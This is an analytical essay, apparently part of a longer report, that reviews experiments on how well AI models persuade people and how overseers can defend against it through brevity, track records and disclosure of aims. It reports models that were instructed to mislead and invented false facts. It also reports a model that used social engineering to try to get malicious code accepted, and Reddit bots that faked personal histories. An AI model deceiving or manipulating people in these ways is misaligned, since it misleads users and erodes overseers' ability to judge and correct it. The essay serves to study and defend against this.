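Hackenburg and colleagues do not know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a long list may be more likely to include the argument that convinces a particular listener, or listeners may take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong. If the length itself impresses people, an overseer could weaken the effect by asking for the three best arguments. If the list works because one argument happens to suit the listener, the overseer who makes that request might just hear that argument sooner.

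The rules of the chat may also have exaggerated the models' advantage in speed. Nobody could paste in text, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. The researchers needed these rules to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they accept that people might do better with prepared answers. A civil servant with a week to write a brief can put 37 claims in it. The models' lead over people therefore probably matters most in live conversation, and may be smaller when the overseer reads a finished document.

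### Listeners did not notice false claims

The experiments also tested whether listeners could sense when a persuader was making things up, an ability every sceptical listener relies on. After each conversation, listeners rated how far the persuader had "lied or made things up". An automated system extracted the persuader's factual claims and checked them against the web. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the listeners' ratings was 0.05.

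The correlation between inaccuracy and suspicion was 0.05, so differences in accuracy account for 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly with persuasion. Earlier conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues had suggested the same.

The true correlation between inaccuracy and suspicion is probably somewhat higher than 0.05. Automated fact-checking makes mistakes and a rating scale measures suspicion crudely, which both pull the correlation towards zero. Persuaders can also be wrong without lying, and listeners who noticed an honest mistake might not have reported it as a lie. But even if these problems had reduced the correlation by two thirds, the true figure would be 0.15, and inaccuracy would explain only about 2% of the variation in suspicion.

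This is a serious problem for calibrated scepticism, because a listener who cannot sense inaccuracy during a conversation has to measure it another way, such as by checking a sample of claims afterwards. Some of the models in these experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so applying the same scepticism to everything a language model writes would be too harsh on some models and too lenient on others.

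Knowing the subject may reduce a model's advantage. The models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue beforehand, against 7.0 points among those who knew less. Better-informed listeners may already have heard many of the facts that a model can quickly supply. But these figures compare models with people, so they don't show how far either moved an informed listener, or whether informed listeners were better at noticing false claims. A lead of 5.4 points is still large, so an overseer should not expect good general knowledge of the subject to cancel a model's advantage.

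### Donations, and what remained months later

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which measured outcomes such as signing real petitions, was the background to the fourth experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that information-packed conversations are less effective at producing political action. A model might therefore persuade people to agree with a position without getting them to act on it.

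In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each listener a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to the charity Save the Children. The 18 human persuaders came from AppcoUK, a firm that raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what an individual donation achieves.

Compared with the control group, listeners gave 21.3p more after talking to the model and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser. The model was therefore more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because it depends heavily on the canvassers' effect, which has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p gap between the model and the canvassers is much more certain, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. More people gave something after talking to the model, and those who gave also gave more. The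 canvassers' long experience was presumably of talking to people in person, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that the experiment's result is overstated because the donations were fractions of a pound. This is a fair criticism of any claim about large gifts. Giving away 50p of a bonus received minutes earlier is not the same kind of decision as setting up a monthly payment, let alone approving a budget. The experiment does show that the models' lead extended beyond rating-scale answers to actual donations.

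In September 2026 the researchers contacted the listeners again. Of those in the policy conversations, 2,782 rated their attitudes again, five to ten months afterwards.

| | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The human persuaders' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The models kept about 14% of their effect, and their lead over the humans shrank to 1.5 points. Neither the model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

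This decay is reassuring for elections, since a campaign would have to reach voters shortly before they vote or keep talking to them. It is much less reassuring for overseers, because they often decide soon after hearing the advice. A manager who signs a contract the same afternoon is still bound by it ten months later, when the adviser's influence on their opinion has nearly gone.

### Doubts about persuasion outside the laboratory

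Several writers accept these results but doubt that we can infer much from them about the wider world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

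The advertising figures are weak evidence about conversations because a video made with AI cannot answer a viewer's objections. Many other things also cause polls to miss. Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more relevant. Some campaigns used chatbots to text voters, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that can hold thousands of conversations in a day. But according to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of respondents stayed engaged for an hour or more.

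If the campaign texted 100,000 voters, 1,700 would reply and between 170 and 340 would stay for a long conversation. If each of those who stayed moved by 13 points, about as far as the listeners in the experiments did, the average movement across everyone texted would be roughly 0.02 to 0.04 points. The chatbot could therefore be more persuasive in conversation than any human canvasser and still have almost no effect on an election.

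Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, also argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. A model's arguments cost almost nothing to produce, so nearly all of the $48 to $75 must go on reaching readers.

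The best evidence for this view comes from a field experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that covertly argued for political positions during ordinary use had little effect on users' views. The paper divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and reports that the chatbot did poorly at both. Many people avoid political content when they have the choice. Those who used the persuading version rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so they seem to have noticed that it was trying to persuade them. People may be better at recognising that an adviser has an agenda than at identifying its false claims.

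Dislike of AI could reduce its reach further. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how 3,600 people in Britain and the United States reacted to the prospect of hearing from a campaign's chatbot. It concludes that people may avoid such contact altogether, which experiments with paid participants cannot detect.

Linch went furthest in October 2026, when he placed AI persuasion between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional and trusted an overall impression of the world more than the experiments. This estimate covers a much wider range of skills than arguing in a chat window, including diplomacy, building relationships and holding a crowd's attention. In December, Linch's *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) placed mid-2026 models between professionals and the best humans in the laboratory, but kept the lower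 estimate for the world outside. This was partly because salespeople and others who persuade for a living have taken up language models much more slowly than programmers have. The two sides disagree less than it seems from their headlines, since the experiments measure persuasion once someone is listening and the doubts are mostly about whether anyone will listen.

### When listening is the job

An overseer can't ignore an adviser the way a voter ignores a text message. A minister has to read the brief before approving it, and a manager who asks a model for a recommendation has chosen the subject and wants an answer. In the calculation about text messages, at most 340 people in 100,000 held a long conversation, but nearly every overseer who consults an adviser will hold one. The paper on the stealth experiment similarly says that a chatbot has the most opportunity to persuade when users raise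 politics themselves.

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants volunteer their attention, do not seem to hold their beliefs very strongly and treat the model as a trusted source by default. This is a good reason to discount the results for voters, but the description also fits many overseers quite well. They have set aside time for the advice, they often have no firm view yet, and they are unlikely to have consulted an adviser they expected to be useless. Machiavelli told his prince to let counsellors speak only on matters he had raised, which is a sensible precaution against unwanted persuasion but does not protect a prince who has asked for advice.

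One case from outside the laboratory fits this reading. Linch describes an experiment in which Zurich researchers secretly posted arguments by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The model's accounts did better than about 98% of human users, partly by inventing personal histories, such as having worked as a trauma counsellor. The researchers deceived people who had not agreed to take part, and dropped the study after an outcry. Much like an overseer, the forum's users had come to hear the other side, though they were not paid for their attention.

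Reviewers are an obvious target for an AI system that needs something approved. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions an incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, which also funded the debater and canvasser experiments. While trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, a model used social engineering to try to get malicious code accepted by the maintainer of an open-source project, who reviews contributions and decides which to include. MIT Sloan describes professionals who questioned a model's answer as part of their work, after which the model kept trying to persuade them.

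*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that people argue back less with a language model, and are more persuaded by it, when they believe it is an AI than when they believe it is a person. Participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. People seem to argue less with an AI because they see little point in arguing with something whose mind they cannot change. The topics were trivial, and an overseer with a budget at stake may argue harder. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people are naturally on guard against machines.

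Other differences favour the overseer. The human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were strangers to their listeners, and the models' lead may not extend to a colleague the overseer has known and trusted for years. The conversations were also short and in writing, whereas a manager can wait overnight before deciding or discuss the decision aloud with someone else. These advantages may shrink if the colleagues have been talking to models too. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post about more capable future systems, argues that such a system could also influence a decision-maker's allies and news sources, so avoiding direct contact with it would not be enough.

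An overseer can also limit how much an adviser writes, which voters and survey participants rarely think of doing. The restricted models were about 4 points less persuasive but still moved listeners by nearly 10 points, which suggests that brevity is only a partial defence against persuasion. Brevity helps more with checking. At two minutes per claim, an overseer would need 74 minutes to check the 37 claims in an average unrestricted conversation and 24 minutes for the 12 in a restricted one. The limit need not make the claims more accurate, and the overseer still has to check them.

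## Quiz takers who learned to discount a misleading model

In February 2025 a team of researchers ran an online quiz. Unlike most of the political and conspiracy experiments, it paid people for right answers and had them deal repeatedly with one persuader. The quiz takers discussed ten questions and knew that the persuader might be trying to mislead them, so they had a reason and a chance to become more sceptical.

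### The quiz

The researchers recruited 1,242 people in the United States and paid each of them £5 for about half an hour. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone as a control group, 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 353 chatted with another participant who acted as the persuader. The 50 most accurate quiz takers who had a persuader (about one in 14) each won a further £10, as did the 50 most persuasive human persuaders.

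Some questions were true-or-false trivia. Others asked quiz takers to choose between the right answer and an invented one, for example whether the Incan or the Shiamesh civilisation lacked a written language. The rest asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. For each question, the researchers told the persuader whether to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Persuaders knew the answers to everything except the forecasts, for which they saw only the recent trend. Quiz takers had up to three minutes per question, and the researchers revealed the answers at the end.

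Some of the false arguments were inventive. When Claude had to deny that Charles Darwin sailed on the Beagle, it told one quiz taker that Darwin's ship was the Endeavour and the Beagle had been Captain Cook's, and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. A human persuader with the same task said that Darwin had sailed on the Terrier, and claimed to have read all of Darwin's letters to the captain.

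The researchers measured compliance, the share of questions on which a listener gives the answer the persuader argued for. They also measured how often the quiz takers were right.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Compliance when the persuader was honest | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Compliance when the persuader was misleading | 45.7% | 35.4% |
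| Accuracy when the persuader was honest (control group: 70.2%) | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy when the persuader was misleading (control group: 70.2%) | 55.1% | 62.4% |

Claude's lead over human persuaders in compliance was about 10 points when it misled people and 3.5 points when it was honest. The smaller lead was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out the easiest questions. The human persuaders were ordinary participants hoping for a £10 prize, so they were much weaker opponents than the champion debaters of the later contests.

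The 45.7% figure overstates how well Claude misled people. The control group, which nobody tried to mislead, got 29.8% of the answers wrong. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people got 44.9% wrong, so Claude caused about 15 extra errors per 100 questions, compared with about eight for human persuaders.

In a follow-up, 374 people took the quiz with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and 185 took it alone. The researchers replaced the forecasts with claims about personal finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek's honest arguments raised accuracy by 8.3 points and its misleading ones lowered it by 17.5. The follow-up had no human persuaders, but it used the same trivia and invented-answer questions as the first experiment. On those questions, quiz takers complied with 34.7% of misleading arguments from DeepSeek, 40.0% from Claude and 28.2% from people. DeepSeek had no clear advantage over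 people when it argued for the right answer.

### How honest an adviser has to be

A quiz taker with a persuader like Claude can gain or lose by listening, depending on how often it is honest. Suppose it argues for the right answer on a share *h* of the questions. The quiz taker's expected accuracy, in per cent, is then

82.4*h* + 55.1(1 − *h*).

Honest persuasion by Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy 12.2 percentage points above the control group's 70.2%, and misleading persuasion lowered it by 15.1 points. Listening to Claude therefore improves accuracy only if it is honest on more than about 55% of questions, or 15.1 / (12.2 + 15.1). If it is honest on 80 questions out of 100, a quiz taker who listens gets about 77 right, seven more than they would alone. If it is honest on 50, they get about 69 right, slightly fewer than they would alone. The same calculation gives a threshold of 50%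 for the human persuaders and 68% for DeepSeek.

The 55% figure is rough, and the true figure could well be 50%, because the difference between how much Claude's honest arguments raised accuracy and how much its misleading ones lowered it was not statistically significant. The figure also depends on how much the listener already knows. People who get 70% right on their own have more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct. Claude's honest arguments corrected a net 41% of the answers people would otherwise have got wrong, while its misleading arguments turned wrong a net 22% of those they would have got right.

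Listening is therefore more worthwhile on harder questions. Without the 12 questions that more than 90% of the control group answered correctly, honest persuasion added 15.3 points and misleading persuasion took away 10.9, so the break-even point falls to about 42%. An overseer who knows little about a subject might gain from an adviser who misleads more than half the time. An expert has more correct answers to lose. If the 41% and 22% rates also applied to someone who gets 90% right alone, that person would benefit only from an adviser who is honest on at least 83% of questions.

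These figures describe people who used some judgement. A quiz taker who always gave the answer Claude argued for would be right only as often as Claude was honest (leaving aside the forecasts, where even honest advice could turn out wrong). That person would do better than working alone only if the adviser was honest more than 70% of the time. The quiz takers' scepticism lowered this threshold to 55%, but it also made them reject some good advice. With an adviser who was honest more than about three quarters of the time, they would have done better by always following its advice.

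The calculation also treats every question as equally important. If the questions on which the adviser misled people mattered twice as much as the others, the break-even point would rise from 55% to 71%. An adviser that is reliable until it lies about something important could do a lot of harm, even with an excellent average.

### Confident wording

The researchers examined Claude's writing style to try to explain its advantage. Its messages averaged 29 words, compared with 13 for the human persuaders, and used more difficult vocabulary. Humans used hedges such as "maybe" and "perhaps" about 40% more often than the models did. The models used many more "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "completely" that express total certainty.

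A mediation analysis estimates how much of the difference between two groups a measured feature accounts for. In this analysis, maximizers accounted for a statistically significant part of Claude's advantage over people. Message length accounted for part of it when the researchers considered length alone, but not when they included the other features.

Psychologists call the tendency to believe confident speakers the confidence heuristic. It is a reasonable rule if people who sound sure usually know more. It was useless with Claude because the researchers had instructed it to avoid disclaimers and to pretend, if asked, that it was always guiding its partner to the right answer. Those instructions may also explain some of the missing hedges, in which case the result is weaker evidence of how models write when they aren't told to sound certain.

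Nobody varied the wording at random, so the confident words may have just accompanied better arguments. The later contests with debaters and canvassers are also evidence against confidence as a general explanation, because the models won them while using fewer emphatic words than people did.

### Compliance fell during the quiz

On the first question, compliance with Claude was about 13 points higher than compliance with the human persuaders. The gap shrank by about 1 point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Compliance with the human persuaders stayed level. Compliance with Claude fell, but the decline was statistically significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers.

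The quiz takers seem to have become better at choosing which of Claude's arguments to reject, rather than losing trust in it generally. Someone who ignored Claude would go back to their own answers, and would agree with about 70% of its honest arguments and 30% of its misleading ones. Compliance could therefore have fallen by 18 points when Claude was honest and by 16 when it was misleading. If people had just become more suspicious, both should have fallen. There was no detectable decline in compliance with honest arguments, although a small one could have been missed.

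Compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after a quiz taker had confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments. There was no such drop after people rejected a human persuader's false argument. This suggests that people who caught the model in an error learned to trust it less.

But people who confidently reject a false argument may be better informed or more stubborn than others, in which case they would have complied less on later questions anyway. The analysis was exploratory, and who caught an error was not random. The comparison with human persuaders is a partial check, because well-informed or stubborn people should also comply less with a human. However, people resisted human persuaders' false arguments more often, so those who rejected one were probably a less unusual group than those who rejected one of Claude's.

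*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) provides some evidence for this worry. The "DGP", or data-generating process, is whatever produces the advice. The researchers asked 377 Americans to judge from 160 photographs whether people were over 21. After each first guess, participants saw an AI system's recommendation and could revise their estimate. They moved less towards the recommendations after the system had made an obvious mistake. But most of this drop disappeared when the researchers compared each participant only with themselves at other times, so much of what looked like learning came from differences between people. The same may be true of the fall from 72.6% to 60.5%. The steady decline over the ten questions is better evidence of learning because it does not depend on singling out the people who caught errors.

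Another possible reason for the decline is that people grew tired of the models' style. The researchers had a newer Claude model count the repeated sentence patterns and rhetorical habits in each quiz taker's chats. It found an average of 5.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for human persuaders, though the models also wrote more and so had more chances to repeat themselves. But repetition should have made Claude's honest arguments less persuasive too, and there was no sign of that, so repetition is a weaker explanation than the errors.

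Prejudice against AI does not explain the decline either. About half of the people with a human persuader thought they were talking to an AI, but they did not become significantly more resistant to wrong arguments as the quiz went on.

### Catching errors without being told

A better test of learned scepticism controls the adviser's record, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Only some students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

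| Student's view on the fifth question | Saw correct answers? | Persuaded by a model that had been right four times | Persuaded by a model that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers trusted the unreliable model less. For the others, its record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Even with feedback, students often discounted the model's advice too little. Those who had watched it get all four answers wrong had good reason to choose the opposite of its next recommendation, yet 61% of the unsure students took its advice.

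The students without feedback rejected many false claims. In one experiment, when the model disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a false one. But they did not come to distrust the model. This seems to contradict the quiz, where people became more sceptical as they played even though they learned the answers only at the end.

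The choice of questions probably explains the difference. Jones and colleagues picked the first four so that each student had been confidently right about two and confidently wrong about the other two. An honest model and a misleading one would therefore each contradict the student's firm beliefs twice, and without the correct answers, the students had little to tell them apart. The quiz, by contrast, included questions that nearly everyone could answer, so people could spot some errors without help, as when Claude argues that the first man on the moon was called Lassie Armstrong.

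An overseer's confidence is also not enough to show that the adviser is wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that people find hard, so most overseers will do better on familiar topics. Still, an overseer who treats every disagreement as the adviser's mistake could learn to distrust an honest adviser.

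How quickly an overseer can learn this way depends on how often the adviser misleads them about something they already know. In the quiz, persuaders argued for the wrong answer about half the time. If the people who scored 70% alone knew 40% of the answers and guessed the rest, they could expect to catch about two false arguments in ten questions. If an adviser misled an overseer on only 5% of questions, and the overseer knew 10% of the answers, the overseer would catch one false argument in every 200 questions on average. An adviser that could guess what the overseer knew might never be caught.

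An overseer can speed this up by mixing in questions whose answers they have already checked, a version of Plutarch's test with absurd proposals. The results apply to the adviser's other work only if the adviser cannot tell which questions are tests. The overseer can also record the adviser's advice on decisions whose outcomes become known and compare it with what happened.

A visible track record may limit a model's persuasiveness more than a person's. In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues gave everyone feedback and compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers. The model persuaded 90% of people on the final question if it had been right every time before, and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The record may have mattered more for the model because people expect a machine to behave consistently.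 Another possible reason is that the human advisers argued badly even when they were right. They made false statements in 35% of conversations where they were defending the truth, compared with about 5% for the model.

Feedback showed people that the adviser was wrong, but not why. Students whose model had been wrong four times rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them. An overseer needs to know whether an adviser is mistaken or deceptive, because honest errors can be about anything, while deceptive ones will tend to serve the adviser's aim.

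## Telling people what the adviser wants

An overseer who knew an adviser's aim could discount its advice from the first conversation, before catching any errors. Many laws and professional codes try to make this possible by requiring advisers to disclose conflicts of interest. A doctor who receives money from a drug company, for example, may have to tell patients about it. But experiments with human advisers suggest that disclosure can leave the listener worse off.

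### When human advisers disclose a conflict of interest

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) ran an experiment in which students guessed the value of the coins in six jars. Some of the 147 students were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, an adviser wrote down a suggested value, and an estimator read it before guessing.

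The researchers paid estimators more for accurate guesses. They paid some advisers the same way, but paid others more if the estimator guessed too high. With some of these conflicted advisers, the estimator also saw a note in large bold type explaining that the adviser's pay depended on how high the guess was. The jars held $18.16 on average. The results come from Cain's doctoral thesis, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

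| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers' average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimators' average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error of the guesses | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimators' pay per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisers' pay per jar | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse, raising the average suggestion by $4.00. Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to make up for this, and their individual guesses became less accurate. They also earned less and the advisers earned more, although both differences narrowly missed statistical significance. The average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right only because the students tended to undervalue the coins and the inflated advice offset this.

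A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this problem by using something easier to value. Estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. They had detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser throughout. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 on average when they did not disclose the conflict and $255,394 when they did. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, but *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that they still earned less than estimators who did not know about the conflict.

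Loewenstein, Cain and Sah give two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. Some expect the listener to discount their advice, so they inflate it. Others feel freer to mislead a listener who has had fair warning. In a follow-up experiment, people judged deliberately misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. A smaller group of advisers toned their advice down because they thought obvious exaggeration would fail.

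The estimators had a hard task even without the extra exaggeration, because the note gave the direction of the adviser's bias but not its size. A plain statement of bad intent may not help much either. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some first read that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be artificially high or low. The warnings had no significant effect, and the students' answers still moved towards the figures they had seen.

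Disclosure can even make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment that Loewenstein, Cain and Sah describe, people chose between two dice rolls for prizes, with one roll worth on average more than twice as much as the other. When an adviser who stood to gain from the worse roll recommended it, 52% of people chose it if the adviser kept this interest secret and 81% if the adviser disclosed it. Those who were told trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when people could choose in private or had time to think. An overseer probably feels less of this pressure with a model than with a person, though it could return when a colleague presents the model's advice as their own.

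Some experiments have found that disclosure works, particularly when listeners get feedback or can punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to prove. In one of them, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave figures outside it, which the feedback exposed. A doctor who recommends a sponsor's drug, by contrast, usually believes in it. Cain has an interest in defending the earlier results. The objection applies to models too, since an overseer would find it just as hard to prove that a model had been selective about which true facts it gave.

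### An AI label and a statement of aim

When the adviser is a model, whoever runs the system can tell the listener what the adviser wants without telling the adviser, so it has no opportunity to exaggerate in response. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, did this in an experiment with 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom from 26 to 31 July 2026.

Each participant rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for two to six rounds, and then rated the policy again. The model argued for the policy on behalf of a campaign. Its instructions, which had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, told it to use many facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade. The researchers used 60 policies on which the earlier experiments had found large effects, so that there would be an effect for a disclosure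 to reduce.

About a third of the participants saw no label. Before the chat, another third saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was a chatbot. A banner repeated this statement throughout the conversation. The rest saw the same card, but it also stated that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for, and explained that it would use facts, data and expert opinions. The card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. Their banner repeated the warning that the chatbot was there to change their opinion.

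| | No label | AI label | AI label, aim and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in support for the policy | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Knew they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label made practically no difference. After adjustment for people's initial views, its estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.1. People had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. The best explanation is that it gave them no new information. Almost everyone who saw no label also knew that they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% of them wrongly remembered seeing one.

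The statement of aim gave people new information, and it reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). Persuasion knowledge rose by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, and self-reported counterarguing, such as looking for flaws in the chatbot's points, rose by 0.5 points on a similar scale. People rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative but were not significantly angrier. They didn't cut the conversation short, and they sent slightly more messages than people who saw no label. They seem to have resisted mainly by thinking harder about what they read.

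However, about half of the shift in opinion remained after people had read exactly what the chatbot's goal was and how it would try to persuade them. This was partly because about a fifth of them could not correctly recall the disclosure afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among people who took it in. If those people would otherwise have moved by about 13 points, a third of the effect remained.

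The experiment measured the change between two ratings but had no group that skipped the conversation, so some of that change may not be due to persuasion. This would make the disclosure look less effective than it was. People who have just read that a chatbot will try to change their opinion may also be reluctant to admit that it succeeded, which would make the disclosure look more effective than it was. The researchers tested the statement of aim, the description of the method and the instruction to conceal as a package, so it is unclear which part mattered most. They suspect that the effect would weaken as people became used to such notices.

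The result also covers only the listener's side of the problem that Cain and colleagues found. The model had no information about which disclosure people had seen. In ordinary use it might have this information, because the listener mentions the disclosure or because its instructions include it. The model could then present itself as more balanced, or add more evidence, much as the human advisers inflated their suggestions.

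### What European law requires

The transparency obligations in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026), two days after the experiment ended. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context, according to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. The law does not prescribe a particular design, and the label in the experiment was probably more prominent than many companies will choose.

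Labels may be more useful where people would not otherwise suspect an AI. The law firm William Fry notes that the Commission's examples include bots on social networks. The Reddit users whom the Zurich researchers' bots deceived would have learned from a label that they were dealing with an AI. But an overseer who asks a chatbot for a recommendation already knows that, so the notice that Article 50 requires gives them no extra protection. An overseer might not know that an AI wrote a report unless it is labelled, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite work by Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

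Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest taking the EU's rules on political advertising as a model instead. Those rules require political adverts to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how. The rules do not cover chatbots, but a similar rule for them would add a statement of aim to the AI label.

People who saw the statement of aim thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, while the label alone had no such effect. A campaign would therefore have good reason to make its statement as mild as possible, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An organisation that buys an AI adviser for its managers could ask for the same in the contract, including the right to read the model's instructions.

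### Whether people argue less with an AI

Tomaino found that people argue back less, and are more persuaded, when they believe their partner is an AI. If this were true in general, an AI label could make a chatbot more persuasive wherever people would otherwise take it for a person. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite a 2025 paper by Boissin and colleagues, which found that a model was similarly persuasive whether people believed it was an AI or a human.

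The difference may come from the topics. Boissin and colleagues studied conspiracy beliefs, whereas Tomaino's topics were trivial. Someone who believes in a conspiracy may defend that belief against anyone, while someone with no strong view may not bother to argue with a machine. This is only a guess, and the label experiment cannot confirm it or rule it out, because nearly everyone in it believed they were talking to an AI.

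Many overseers are closer to Tomaino's participants, since they ask for advice before they have a firm view. Fortunately, people's reluctance to argue with machines seems changeable. People who read the chatbot's instructions knew it was an AI, but they were about twice as likely to disagree with it openly as people who saw only the label.

### Warnings of political bias

Listeners also hear about an adviser's motives from its critics. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested the effect of such warnings in an experiment with 2,144 Americans. Each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, instructed not to invent evidence, tried to talk them out of one such belief in three exchanges.

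Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read the same warning and details of political donations by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party. Another group read a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them, and a control group read nothing.

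In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 among people who read the shorter warning of party bias and by 0.86 among those who read the longer one. The longer warning cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and the share of people who gave up the belief entirely from 34% to 22%. As in the British experiment, people who read the longer warning resisted by arguing. They wrote more and disputed more, and there was little sign that they simply dismissed the model.

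The general warning had no measurable effect. People who read it did not know what the adviser wanted, so they could not tell which claims to doubt.

The warnings of party bias indicated which way the model supposedly leaned, but people do not seem to have used this information well. The model was arguing for the economists' consensus, so those who resisted it stayed further from expert opinion than they otherwise would have. The warnings also reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken belief was typical of the person's own party. For example, a Republican who supports rent control might read that the model leans left, then see it argue against rent control, a policy more popular on the left. An argument that runs against the speaker's supposed bias normally deserves extra weight, because a biased source would be less likely to make it. Yet the warning appears to have made such arguments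 less persuasive too.

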